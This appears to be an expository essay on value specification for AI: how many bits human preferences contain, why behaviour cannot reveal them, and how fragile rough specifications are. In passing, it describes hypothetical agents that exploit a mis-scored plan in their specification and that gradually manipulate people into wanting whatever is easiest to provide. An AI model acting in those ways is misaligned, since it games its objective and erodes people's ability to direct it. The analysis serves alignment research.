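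But the line leaves several things unspecified. Oesterheld describes how someone might choose the two probabilities on the right of Bayes' theorem but doesn't fix them. Choosing P(structure | u) requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but doubles their weight in the total, so comparing individuals requires another rule. The sum may not converge to a finite value, and its value can depend on the order of addition. Nobody could compute it even for a simple automaton, and applying it to our world would require translating it into the laws of real physics.

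The formula may also count the wrong things. A pattern of 300 cells contains 2^300, or about 10^90, smaller sets of cells, and each one enters the sum separately at every step. Oesterheld relies on the formula assigning meaningless structures constant utility functions, which don't affect the ranking of histories. He concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum.

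### Telling what people want from how they err

Oesterheld's formula assumes that agents are roughly rational, but people make systematic mistakes. An observer has to decide which of a person's actions reflect her wishes and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behaviour can't settle this, and argued that a preference for simple explanations can't either.

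They describe a person with two parts. The *reward function* R is what she wants, and the *planner* p is everything that turns wants into actions, including her intelligence and her biases. Together, R and p produce her *policy* π, which is what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π. The agent knows π perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

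Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the agent then does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Suppose a man walks to work when he could drive, and smokes whenever somebody offers him a cigarette. All of these explanations predict exactly what he does:

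| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The reasonable one | Good health | Well, except when tempted |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | By fixed habits, whatever he wants |
| Greedy planner | To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid everything he does | By always taking the worst option |
| The reasonable one reversed | Bad health | Badly, except when tempted |

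The three explanations in the middle are *degenerate* and very short. Each one needs only a description of the man's behaviour and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying its planner to its reward must produce the behaviour. An agent that adopted the reversed explanation would try to make the man ill, yet that explanation is nearly the same length as the reasonable one. It adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, and the two cancel.

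Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. The proof doesn't establish this, but they give several arguments for it. One is that the reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and in one person depending on the order of the questions. And thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

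In a forum discussion of the paper, one critic argued that simplicity may be enough. The degenerate explanations contain a full description of the man's behaviour, and the shortest way to produce that description might be to combine his real wishes with his real way of choosing. A search for short programs would then find the reasonable explanation first. The critic compared this with physics, which explains events by combining laws with starting conditions. Physicists could also divide up the events in absurd ways, or reverse a law and cancel the reversal elsewhere, but preferring simplicity still works for them.

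The reply in the paper's defence was that physicists are trying to predict events, while the agent can already predict everything the man does. No prediction can test how the agent then splits his behaviour into wishes and errors. The reasonable explanation also determines how far each of his actions falls short of what he wants. If nobody can calculate those errors from his behaviour alone, an explanation that contains them must be longer. The critic answered that an explanation can contain extra information without being longer, since the laws of physics also determine what would have happened in other circumstances. The critic didn't believe the hypothesis but thought the paper had failed to rule it out.

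Even if the critic is right, the reasonable explanation may be only slightly shorter than the unreasonable ones. If each unreasonable explanation is ten bits longer, a simplicity prior favours the reasonable one over each rival by about a thousand to one. But changing the programming language can alter the lengths by more than ten bits and could make the reversed explanation shorter, so it would be unsafe to rely on the choice of language to protect the man's health.

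An agent that can read brains as well as watch behaviour has more evidence, but it still needs a rule for interpreting that evidence. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It therefore leaves the murder out of his volition. Most people would agree, but the AI has to assume that Fred's hope counts for more than his hatred. Christiano's proposal lets the simulated person correct her own errors, which assumes that her final conclusion is her real judgement and not another mistake.

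Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. If a few pages of such assumptions were enough, pointing to people would still give a short specification. A person would have to supply the information about values in those pages, because nobody can get it from behaviour alone.

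### Letting people keep choosing

Some questions may have no answer until people decide them. Yudkowsky expects that humanity's course will sometimes be unpredictable because it depends on decisions people haven't made. In those cases, he wants the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He also doubts that one grand theory will answer every moral question.

A specification could go further and set only background rules, few enough for anyone to learn, with no end state. People would go on choosing within those rules. Yudkowsky describes something like this as a good place to live, though he leaves it to humanity to decide whether to adopt it.

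If an optimised future can reflect no more value information than the preferences behind it, that limit is fixed only for an agent that stops observing people. The limit rises if people keep having new experiences and the agent keeps responding to their choices. For example, before the girl who loved her grandmother's company was born, nobody's brain contained that attachment, so an agent could not have learned it from the people alive then. But the agent could have followed a short rule that left her free to form it.

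As a rough estimate, if ten billion people each make one yes-or-no decision a year about the world they share, and the agent can't predict any of these decisions, they supply ten billion bits a year, more than one copy of the genome can store. If the agent predicts each decision correctly 90 percent of the time, each supplies about 0.47 bits, for a total of about 4.7 billion. The real figure would be lower, because people influence one another and often decide for the same reasons.

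Some of this would be noise. If chance determines whether a town builds a tower or a bridge, the outcome adds a bit of information to history without making the town any better. But people who grow up with the bridge may come to love it, as the Welsh girl came to depend on her language, and then losing it would matter.

It is also hard to tell whether later generations add values or only uncover what earlier ones already implied. Yudkowsky imagines how people in 1800 would react to America in 2000, and expects that even most abolitionists would be horrified by interracial marriage. Its later acceptance fits both accounts. More knowledge and thought might have led the abolitionists to accept it, in which case their values already implied it, or the change might have depended on events that nobody could have predicted, in which case the value was new.

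The same example leads Yudkowsky to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. He considers appointing a *Last Judge*, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and answer yes or no. This single bit could stop a disaster but wouldn't reveal what was wrong with the outcome. People living in the future can explain much more. In his comparison with zoos, Dearnaley notes that a keeper may see that an animal is unhappy without knowing why, whereas humans would give an AI many complaints and suggestions.

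The agent also influences the experiences from which people form new preferences, so some of the new information may come from the agent and not from them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest testing for manipulation by checking whether the agent pushes a person into situations where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward function. But the test requires knowing that function, which can't be inferred from behaviour without normative assumptions. If the specification names no end state, there is also no original goal to compare with the result. An agent could gradually lead people to want whatever is easiest to provide, and they might agree to every step.

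## How complicated a future simple preferences can produce

Once an agent has a finished utility function and stops consulting people, a short proof limits how much information the best outcome can contain. The proof bears on the fourth premise of the low-information argument, that an optimised future can reflect no more value information than the preferences behind it. A commenter posted the proof under Wei Dai's 2010 essay *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, which argues that complicated values may still lead to a simple future.

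### Checking every outcome

Let S be a finite set of possible outcomes and U a utility function that a program can compute. A second program can go through S in a fixed order, compute U for each outcome and remember the best one so far, replacing it only when another scores strictly higher. At the end it prints the outcome it remembers, x. This program needs instructions for U, instructions for listing S, and a loop that is the same whatever U and S are. So

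K(x) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + c,

where c is the length of the loop. The formula assumes that each program marks its own end. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains that otherwise the combined program must also record where one part stops and the next begins, which adds a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The set of possible futures, S, can be huge and still take few instructions to list. Suppose S contains every string of 10^120 bits, the utility function takes 1,000 bits to write down, and the number 10^120 and a loop that checks every string take another 500. Then 1,500 bits are enough to describe the first future in the list that has the highest utility.

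In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the matter and energy in the observable universe could store about 10^90 bits if every particle took part, and that counting gravity raises the total to about 10^120. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses his result to argue that an agent's model of the world needs only finite sets. The capacity grows with the square of the universe's age, so it would still be below 10^124 bits in a trillion years.

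No agent could run this search. Lloyd also estimated that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. Just 400 yes/no features give 2^400 possible outcomes, or about 2.6 × 10^120, so checking them all would exceed that limit even at one operation each. The proof shows that the best outcome has a short description, but a real agent has to look for good outcomes by cleverer methods and may settle on one that isn't the best.

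### Short descriptions of intricate things

Another commenter under Dai's essay thought people more often make the opposite mistake of inferring complicated values from a complicated outcome. The goal of having as many offspring as possible fits in one line, but pursuing it leads to immense diversity. The goal of winning at Go has led to elaborate Go-playing programs. The commenter also mentioned the r-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life.

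The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The r-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into 25 small objects with 116 live cells between them. The starting pattern would be hard to guess from these objects. But the rules, the five starting cells and the number 1,103 describe the result completely, and the commenter conceded that it isn't complex in Kolmogorov's sense.

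Go is similar. The board allows about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so no search could cover them all, and nobody knows what a perfect game looks like. But the first perfect game has a short description, since the rules and a search loop determine it.

The commenter objected that a program fast enough to be useful would need much more than a loop, such as heuristics and clever shortcuts. That is true, but the shortcuts themselves may have a short description. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random settings. It ended with millions of learned numbers, which can be reproduced from the training code and the random numbers used during training.

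The r-pentomino's evolution and a perfect game of Go both have short descriptions but take a lot of computation to work out. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A string of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a string of ten thousand 1s is shallow because a short program can produce it quickly. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives life as its prime example of a deep object. It gives the middle column of a cellular automaton as a probable example, where computing N cells takes a number of operations proportional to N².

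*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) restates the exact definition of logical depth. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Any quick explanation of the object therefore has to contain at least s bits of unexplained coincidence. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* similarly describes complex states as ones that would be implausible without a long causal history.

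An object can be deep without containing much information. Bennett imagines rerunning the earth's history, using a deterministic rule that only looks random to settle every chance event. The resulting plants and animals would have very short descriptions but be about as deep as real ones. A thousand-bit utility function could therefore pick out a future with as much history and structure as the earth has had, without violating the formula for K(x). The "simple future" in the low-information argument's conclusion can only mean a future with a short description, which need not be dull to live in.

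Bennett's *slow growth law* limits how quickly an agent could build such a future. It states that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. In his example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile broth greatly increases the organised complexity in the flask, but the millions that grow from it add little more, because copying a deep object doesn't make it much deeper. By this measure, a galaxy full of copies of one happy mind is about as deep as the single mind.

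### What the future inherits from the present

The bound also has to include the world as it is now. Suppose the woman with the obedient agent tells it, "Keep everyone who is alive now, with their memories." This takes 52 characters, or about 52 bits at the earlier estimate of one bit per character of English. If each of eight billion people remembers 10^9 bits, as Landauer estimated, the resulting future contains up to 8 × 10^18 bits that her instruction didn't supply. That is a billion gigabytes. (The true figure is lower, because people remember many of the same things.)

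If w is a full description of the present world, and U can refer to it, the bound becomes

K(x) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + K(w) + c.

K(w), the information needed to describe the world, could be much larger than all the other terms on the right-hand side. It includes the details of coastlines, languages, the genomes of every living species, and the scar on one man's knee. In reply to a commenter's example of a galaxy-conquering civilisation, someone remarked that describing a real one would take a great many bits, and that those bits would have come from the galaxy.

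So simple preferences don't guarantee a future that contains little information in total. But for someone who already has a full description of the present, describing the first of the best futures can't take many more bits than describing the preferences.

This helps the woman a great deal. Much of what people would hate to lose is inherited detail, such as their friends, their songs and the layout of their town, and a short wish to preserve these things covers all of it. But these details last only if something in the preferences protects them. An agent that wanted only pleasure would have no reason to preserve the songs, and could use the matter in the town for something that produced more pleasure.

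### Equally good futures

The search program breaks ties by printing the first of the best outcomes, but a real agent may end up with any of them. One participant in the discussion under Dai's essay gave the example of sin x = 0. This simple problem has a simple solution, x = 0, but every whole multiple of π is also a solution. If the multiplier is a random thousand-digit number, writing the solution down takes about 3,300 bits. A defender of the bound then narrowed the claim to say that no simple problem has only complicated solutions. Someone replied that they weren't sure, and suggested that finding the smallest number that no English sentence of under ten thousand words can describe might be an exception.

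When many outcomes are equally good, most of them need long descriptions, because few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. If 2^m futures tie, all but about one in a thousand need at least m − 10 bits to describe. Bédard notes that the same count holds for a reader who already has other data, such as the utility function and the full set of outcomes.

Suppose a future has ten billion houses, each front door can be any of eight colours, and nobody cares which. The colours can contribute up to three bits per house, or 3 × 10^10 bits in total, almost five times as much as one copy of the human genome can store. The agent could let the doors keep their current colours, in which case the information would come from history, or it could choose the colours by tossing coins. But if it painted every door the first colour on its list out of habit, the doors would add almost no information.

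An agent that accepts outcomes close to the best can choose from even more futures. Suppose a future has a million yes/no features, and its score is the number that are "yes". The single best future is trivial to describe, since every feature is "yes". But an agent that stops within one percent of the best score can leave up to 10,000 features at "no", and there are roughly 2^80,000 ways to choose them. Almost any future such an agent produces would take about 80,000 bits to describe.

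A 2023 forum essay on whether humanity could safely hand its future to a "utopia-maximizer" argued that an agent pursuing a simple preference normally leaves much of the world free to vary. Its first example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent has no reason to freeze the paperclips in place, because they can orbit one another and their atoms can vibrate without changing the number of paperclips. Similarly, an enormous number of different worlds would satisfy a preference for people to flourish. People could move house, fall out, form new friendships and reorganise their societies, and the preference would be satisfied equally well as long as nothing went badly wrong. The essay compares the agent to a safety net.

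Simple preferences can produce a complicated future because preferences about high-level things leave most low-level details open. "I'm happy" is compatible with a vast number of arrangements of the atoms in a person's body. The essay also expressed the hope that abstract preferences would conflict less, since someone who loves pizza and someone who loves seafood can agree that there should be tasty food.

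A commenter replied that agreement of this kind can be empty. If we describe the world as either "good" or "bad", and the possible actions as "stay" and "swap", everyone will choose to swap a bad world for a good one, though they may still disagree completely about which worlds are good. The essay's author answered that many abstractions are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's values. For example, a long description of interacting particles may turn out to describe two bodies in orbit, whatever the observer cares about. This argument is convincing for orbits and perhaps for food. It is less convincing for "flourishing", because most of the disagreement is about what the word means, and any definition precise enough for an agent to use takes additional bits to specify.

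By Lloyd's figures, human preferences could leave almost all of the universe's details unspecified. Suppose the future holds ten trillion people, each with 10^9 bits of memory, and that recording their surroundings takes a thousand times as many bits as their memories. That record would be about 10^25 bits. Even if people had a preference about every detail in it, the matter and energy in the observable universe could hold 10^65 times as much. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) later gave a figure for the universe's entropy that corresponds to about 4.5 × 10^104 bits. The largest share belongs to supermassive black holes, and presumably nobody has a preference about how their insides are arranged.

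Most of this freedom is harmless, because nobody cares where each molecule goes. It becomes serious if it extends to questions such as whether the future should have kings. If the woman is indifferent about kings, either answer is equally good for her and the agent can't choose wrongly. But she may instead have a gap in her preferences, so that neither future is better for her and they aren't equally good either. In that case, it is much less clear that the agent may decide by habit.

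### Values that stop scaling

In his essay, Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a wish to fill the universe with matter arranged for pure pleasure, which he cares about far more than everything else. While this remains impossible, the alien behaves much like a human. If he ever passes his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe will become rather simple, even though his values are at least as complicated as ours.

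Dai suspected that humans might resemble the alien. People have many values that don't reduce to one another, but most seem to be satiable: a limited amount of resources satisfies them completely. A person who owned a galaxy could have all the food, comfort and concerts she wanted while using very little of it. The few values that aren't satiable would then determine what most of the galaxy looked like.

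The arithmetic depends on how values combine. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an *additive* utility as one of the form

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ),

where each X is a feature of the outcome. The form assumes that the contribution of one feature doesn't depend on the others. Suppose someone has five satiable values, each of which needs one unit of resources and is then worth 100. A sixth value is worth 1 for every unit spent on it, without limit. An agent that knows all six values pays for the satiable ones first. Another agent knows only the sixth.

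| Units of resources | Total with all six values | Total with the scaling value only | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 10 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1,495 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,495 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

With five units or fewer, this person would spend nothing on the sixth value, so an observer might never discover it. If the budget were a million units, the person would spend all but five of them on that value.

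Dai concluded from this that if only a few values scale, people might get nearly everything they want from an AI that has just those values, and somebody might be able to write them down by hand. The small loss would have to be weighed against the risk that a method for extracting the full set of values goes wrong. In the example with a million units, leaving out the five satiable values loses about one part in 2,000. The short list would therefore be the better choice if it carried no risk of losing everything and the full method carried a risk greater than one in 2,000.

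The result changes if the total is the product of all six values. Meeting the five satiable values and spending the rest on the sixth gives 100^5 × 999,995, or about 10^16. Leaving out the five gives zero, however large the budget. Dai noted this himself, and said that any satiable values that interact with the scaling ones in this way would have to go on the list too.

People's values probably interact to some extent. Someone may want as many happy people as possible but give no weight to the happiness of people who are imprisoned. Freedom is then a condition on her scaling value, the number of happy people, although she may not want unlimited amounts of freedom. To use Dai's shortcut, she would have to know which of her values are such conditions, and finding out could be nearly as hard as listing all her values.

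The relative sizes matter as well. If each of the five satiable values were worth 100,000, leaving them out would lose a third of the total even with a million units. (Philosophers also disagree about whether value can grow without limit at all.)

Many values may be neither satiable nor linear. Suppose each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before but always adds some, so that the value of spending x units is the logarithm of x. If one value has three times the weight of another, the agent does best by giving it three quarters of the resources and the other one quarter, whatever the size of the budget. An agent with a hundred such values would devote part of the galaxy to each. Dai's simple future requires a sharper division between satiable values and linear ones.

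A person might also have no values that scale. The agent in the example would then spend five units and have no reason to prefer one use of the remaining 999,995 to another. If each remaining unit could take only two forms, there would be 2^999,995 equally good futures. This is the other branch of the low-information argument, in which preferences leave the future undetermined.

Dai said he was unsure which of these cases humans are in. He pointed out that people who knew their own preferences perfectly would already know the answer, and could picture the universe as it would be if they could shape it. People seem bad at this. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Robin Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice, and would rather think about the question if it ever came up. Yudkowsky observed that most agents with utility functions shouldn't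 find it so hard to describe their perfect universe.

People who do describe a utopia often enlarge what they already want. A preacher named George Hawes described Heaven as a city 15,000 miles square, built of diamond, with twelve gates, room for 100 billion souls, and no locks, courts or policemen. Yudkowsky worried that any human attempt to describe a utopia would resemble an ape's plan to use human intelligence to get more bananas. Such descriptions are equally consistent with people wanting more of a few things and having no view on the rest, and with people failing to imagine anything else.

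A commenter doubted that even the alien's universe would be simple. To fill the universe with pleasure, an agent would have to master fusion, build molecular machines, travel between galaxies and defeat any civilisation that stood in its way. Others replied that an agent with a magic button could skip all this, and that the complexity people care about is that of conscious minds and their societies, which has little to do with an optimiser's machinery. A simple goal can require intricate means, which might have to stay in place for ever to maintain the result. But nobody would live in this machinery, so such a future would offer very little to someone who hoped for a varied civilisation.

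### Whether a wish for novelty is enough

Adding a short instruction such as "don't repeat yourself" to the preferences might rule out a monotonous future. People get bored, but Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), part of a series of essays on what he called fun theory, that an intelligent agent wouldn't develop human boredom automatically. An agent with a fixed goal needs variety only while it is still looking for the best option, and can then repeat it forever. If people want a future with variety, the wish for variety has to be among the preferences.

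The complexity of the result depends on what counts as new. If the agent counts distinct experiences and gives no credit for repeats, then in a large enough universe it would produce every possible experience once, and that collection has a very short description. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library like this, containing every possible book of 410 pages in an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each page has 40 lines of 80 symbols, so a typical book takes about six million bits to describe, even though the whole library can be described in one sentence.

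The real universe is too small to contain every possible experience. If each experience takes 10^9 bits to record, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible experiences, but 10^90 bits have room for only 10^81 of them. Under a preference for novelty alone, any 10^81 different experiences are equally good. The preference therefore barely narrows down which experiences occur, and chance or the agent's habits would determine the rest.

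The agent could try to make the future as complicated as possible, in Kolmogorov's sense, instead of counting experiences. This preference is also short, but the bound doesn't apply to it, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every string. Bédard proves this with a version of a paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself has nineteen syllables. Suppose a program could compute K. Then a slightly longer program could try the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found one with K greater than some large B, and print it. Apart from fixed instructions, the longer program only has to contain B, which takes about 2 log₂ B bits. For large B, the program would be much shorter than B bits, but it would describe a number whose shortest description is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction.

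This is an exception to the search bound, but an unappealing one. An agent that wanted the greatest possible description length could come very close to it by filling the universe with coin tosses. In the forum discussion *Complexity based moral values*, one participant agreed that people don't regard something entirely random as complex. Aaronson observes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the complexity or interestingness of physical systems seems to rise to a peak and then fall, while their entropy only increases. If so, an agent that preferred entropy would push the universe past its most interesting state.

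The bound applies again if the agent uses a computable measure instead of description length. Suppose it measures novelty by how little an ordinary compression program can shrink a record of the future. It could then fill the universe with the binary digits of π. The compression program would find no pattern in them, even though a few lines of code can generate them all.

A measure that ignores noise would do better. Aaronson proposed one that Bennett summarises as roughly the length of the shortest program that can quickly generate a range of things in which the object would look typical. Coin tosses score very low because a short program can toss coins. Bennett prefers logical depth, which is low for both noise and endless copies. But depth isn't what people want from novelty either. A table of the best move in every position of an enormous board game would be extremely deep, even if nobody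 were alive to read it.

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky judged novelty by what a mind learns. His example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man who lives as software has altered his mind to delight in carving table legs. He has made more than 160,000, all different in their details. Yudkowsky thought such a life was missing something, because there can be little left to learn after the first few hundred legs. By the same standard, noughts and crosses stops being novel once a player understands it, even if a particular sequence of moves is new.

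This is much closer to what people mean, but it takes more bits to specify. The agent needs to know which differences are a new lesson and which are only another table leg. It also needs to know whether the lesson or the feeling matters. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom from boringness, which is a property of a life. Advanced technology could abolish the feeling by altering people's brains. If the woman only wants nobody to feel bored, her agent could give everyone the carver's contentment and then repeat one pleasant afternoon for ever. If she objects to boringness, the agent has to know what makes a life boring.

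She could leave that judgement to the people concerned, and tell the agent that nobody should have to live through a year they would have found boring before anyone altered their minds. This instruction is still only a sentence or two long, but it could lead to a varied future because it refers to billions of people with different tastes, who would supply most of the information about what the variety should be.

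## How exact the specification has to be

Most of the estimates so far count the bits needed to reproduce someone's preferences exactly, but a rough copy may need far fewer. Suppose the woman with the obedient agent has a complete utility function U, and would accept any future worth at least 90 percent of the best one, with extinction counting as zero. Her agent then needs only a function V whose best outcome scores at least 90 percent of the maximum under U. She has to supply as many bits as the shortest such V contains. If only near-perfect copies of U qualify, she has to supply almost all of U.

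### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morals in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has found love or made a discovery when it has done neither. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that all of them would.

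Yudkowsky also compares values to a telephone number. If you dial only nine of the ten digits correctly, the person who answers is no more like your friend than anyone else. Roger Dearnaley, who estimated the size of human values at 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, replies that this is peculiar to telephone numbers, whose digits have almost nothing to do with the personality of whoever answers. He expects information about human welfare to have more structure.

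How much error a specification can tolerate also depends on how it is encoded. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone starts mutating an exact thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. A definition compressed as far as possible has no redundancy, so changing one bit can turn it into something unrelated, while a misspelled English sentence usually keeps its meaning. Writing every bit three times and taking the majority would protect the definition against any single copying error, but would take 3,000 bytes instead of 1,000. No encoding would correct a mistake the author made about what happiness is.

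### Essentials and details

Dearnaley doubts that every part of human values is equally vital. That would require either a huge coincidence or a system in which everything interacts strongly with everything else, and evolved systems tend not to be so interdependent because it makes them fragile. Many parts of an aeroplane can cause a crash if they fail, but the seats, galley and entertainment system mostly can't. Medicine and parenting also have a fairly small core of essentials and a large body of detail. He thinks even bad parents get about 90 percent of parenting right, and that the step from 99 to 99.9 percent separates good parents from perfect ones.

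He admits that the percentage alone isn't enough. Someone who has memorised 99.99 percent of a medical textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds is a dangerous doctor. By his estimate of the total, 0.1 percent is between 100 kilobytes and a gigabyte. "Don't replay one experience for ever" takes about forty bytes, so a specification could omit it and still be far more than 99.9 percent complete. His argument therefore works only if the builders know which parts are essential and get those right.

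It also requires the AI not to work against people. In security, nearly everything is essential because an intelligent opponent looks for the one mistake. Dearnaley thinks humans would lose any contest with a superhuman AI and should therefore enter only cooperative games with one.

An agent can exploit mistakes in a specification without being hostile. Suppose a specification scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly, on a scale that goes up to 100, but mistakenly gives the remaining plan 150. Someone who picks a plan at random will get a wrongly scored one about once in a thousand times, while an agent that picks the plan with the highest score will get one every time.

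In Dearnaley's most persuasive example, people can correct their errors. Human explorers find the remains of an alien species that wiped itself out, along with its books and videos, and want to raise a new generation of the aliens using lifelike puppets as parents. A sceptic objects that alien values are so fragile that getting them 99.99 percent right would still ruin the children. Dearnaley finds that implausible, because good alien parents wouldn't be 99.99 percent right either, and the children could complain as soon as they learned to talk. He thinks the humans would probably soon do better than abusive alien parents. The example supports using a rough specification that the agent keeps revising. That is a much weaker claim than saying an agent could safely maximise a rough specification for ever.

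### Errors that add and errors that multiply

The harm an error does depends on how values combine. Suppose the worth of a future depends on ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and the agent achieves 0.9 on all of them. The future is worth 90 percent of the maximum if its worth is the average of the factors, but only 35 percent (0.9^10) if it is their product.

| What the agent achieves | Average | Product |
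|---|---|---|
| Ten factors at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Ten factors at 99% | 99% | 90% |
| A hundred factors at 99% | 99% | 37% |
| Nine factors at 100% and one at zero | 90% | 0% |

Reaching 90 percent of the best possible value takes more precision when factors multiply than when they are averaged, but only about four times as many bits to specify their levels. If a thousand factors multiply, each has to be within about 0.01 percent of its best level. Choosing among the roughly 9,500 levels this requires takes about 13 bits per factor, or 13,000 in total. If the factors are averaged, ten levels are enough, which takes 3.3 bits per factor, or 3,300 in total. Omitting a factor is a greater danger than specifying one too imprecisely.

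The logarithmic values in the last section behave the same way, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Suppose one value should get 75 percent of the resources and another 25 percent, but the agent believes the right split is 70 to 30. This mistake is only as bad for the woman as losing 0.6 percent of her resources. The danger, as in the theorem about omitted attributes, is that the agent doesn't know about the smaller value and gives it nothing. That value then contributes the logarithm of zero, which is infinitely bad.

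*Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. But if harm grows smoothly with distance from the best outcome, a small change in the function's numbers moves that optimum only slightly. According to the note, a substantial share of the approximate values an AI might actually end up with would probably lead to catastrophe, and another substantial share to good outcomes.

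### How much of the best a good future achieves

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how wide a range of futures would be very good. They give extinction a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* is worth more than 0.9 and a *mostly-great* future more than 0.5. They chose the Greek prefix for "good" because a eutopia needn't be perfect.

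The numbers are defined by comparing futures with gambles. A future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who scores a wonderful world at 0.4 therefore has to say that a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best future and a 50 percent chance of extinction is better than having that world for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill didn't find this obvious, and they note that someone could accept that the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take it.

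They test the idea on a world they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. The woman's list of wishes would lead to something like this. But many moral views imply that such a world could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it noticing:

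- A galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times more than a society confined to one solar system.
- The best population might be enormous with modest lives, or small with excellent ones.
- If digital minds can have good or bad lives, people might treat them as property. Or they might give them full voting rights, after which the minds could outnumber humans and replace human values.
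- If wellbeing is only pleasure, rich lives full of friendship and achievement might waste resources. If it is more than pleasure, a future of blissful machines might be worth almost nothing.
- The first settlers of other star systems could permanently claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

For many of these questions, no answer is safe on every reasonable view. Recording the answers might take very few bits. Five such questions with two possible answers each would need only five bits, but an agent that guessed at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

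Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so one very low factor could remove most of the value. They compare this to a person who has good friends, money and physical health but severe depression, and whose life may be closer to average than to the best. They also give an example with six scores, five between 0.87 and 0.99 and one of 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

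In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If we take the best feasible future to be the one at the 99.99th percentile, as their definition does, it scores about 0.64, and a mostly-great future needs half that, about 0.32. In this model, 0.6 percent of futures reach that threshold. If value were the average of the same five factors, 62 percent of futures would be mostly great.

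The result depends on the factors being independent. Wealth, peace and better knowledge might improve many of them at once. If all five always had the same score, about 13 percent of futures would be mostly great, even though the scores are still multiplied. The model illustrates how a few failures can ruin a future that is good on average, but nobody has measured the real factors or how they vary together.

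### Which views are easy to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and *fussy* if few do. As a rough threshold, a view is fussy if fewer than 1 percent of futures would be mostly great, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They sort views mainly by whether value has an upper limit.

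| Moral view | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Fussy | Nearly all resources must go to almost the best possible use |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Fussy | Humanity changes the total so little that its share is still roughly proportional to resources |
| Humanity's contribution has a very high limit | Fussy | No feasible future gets near the limit |
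| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with goods and bads counted separately | Fussy | A tiny amount of bad outweighs much of the good |
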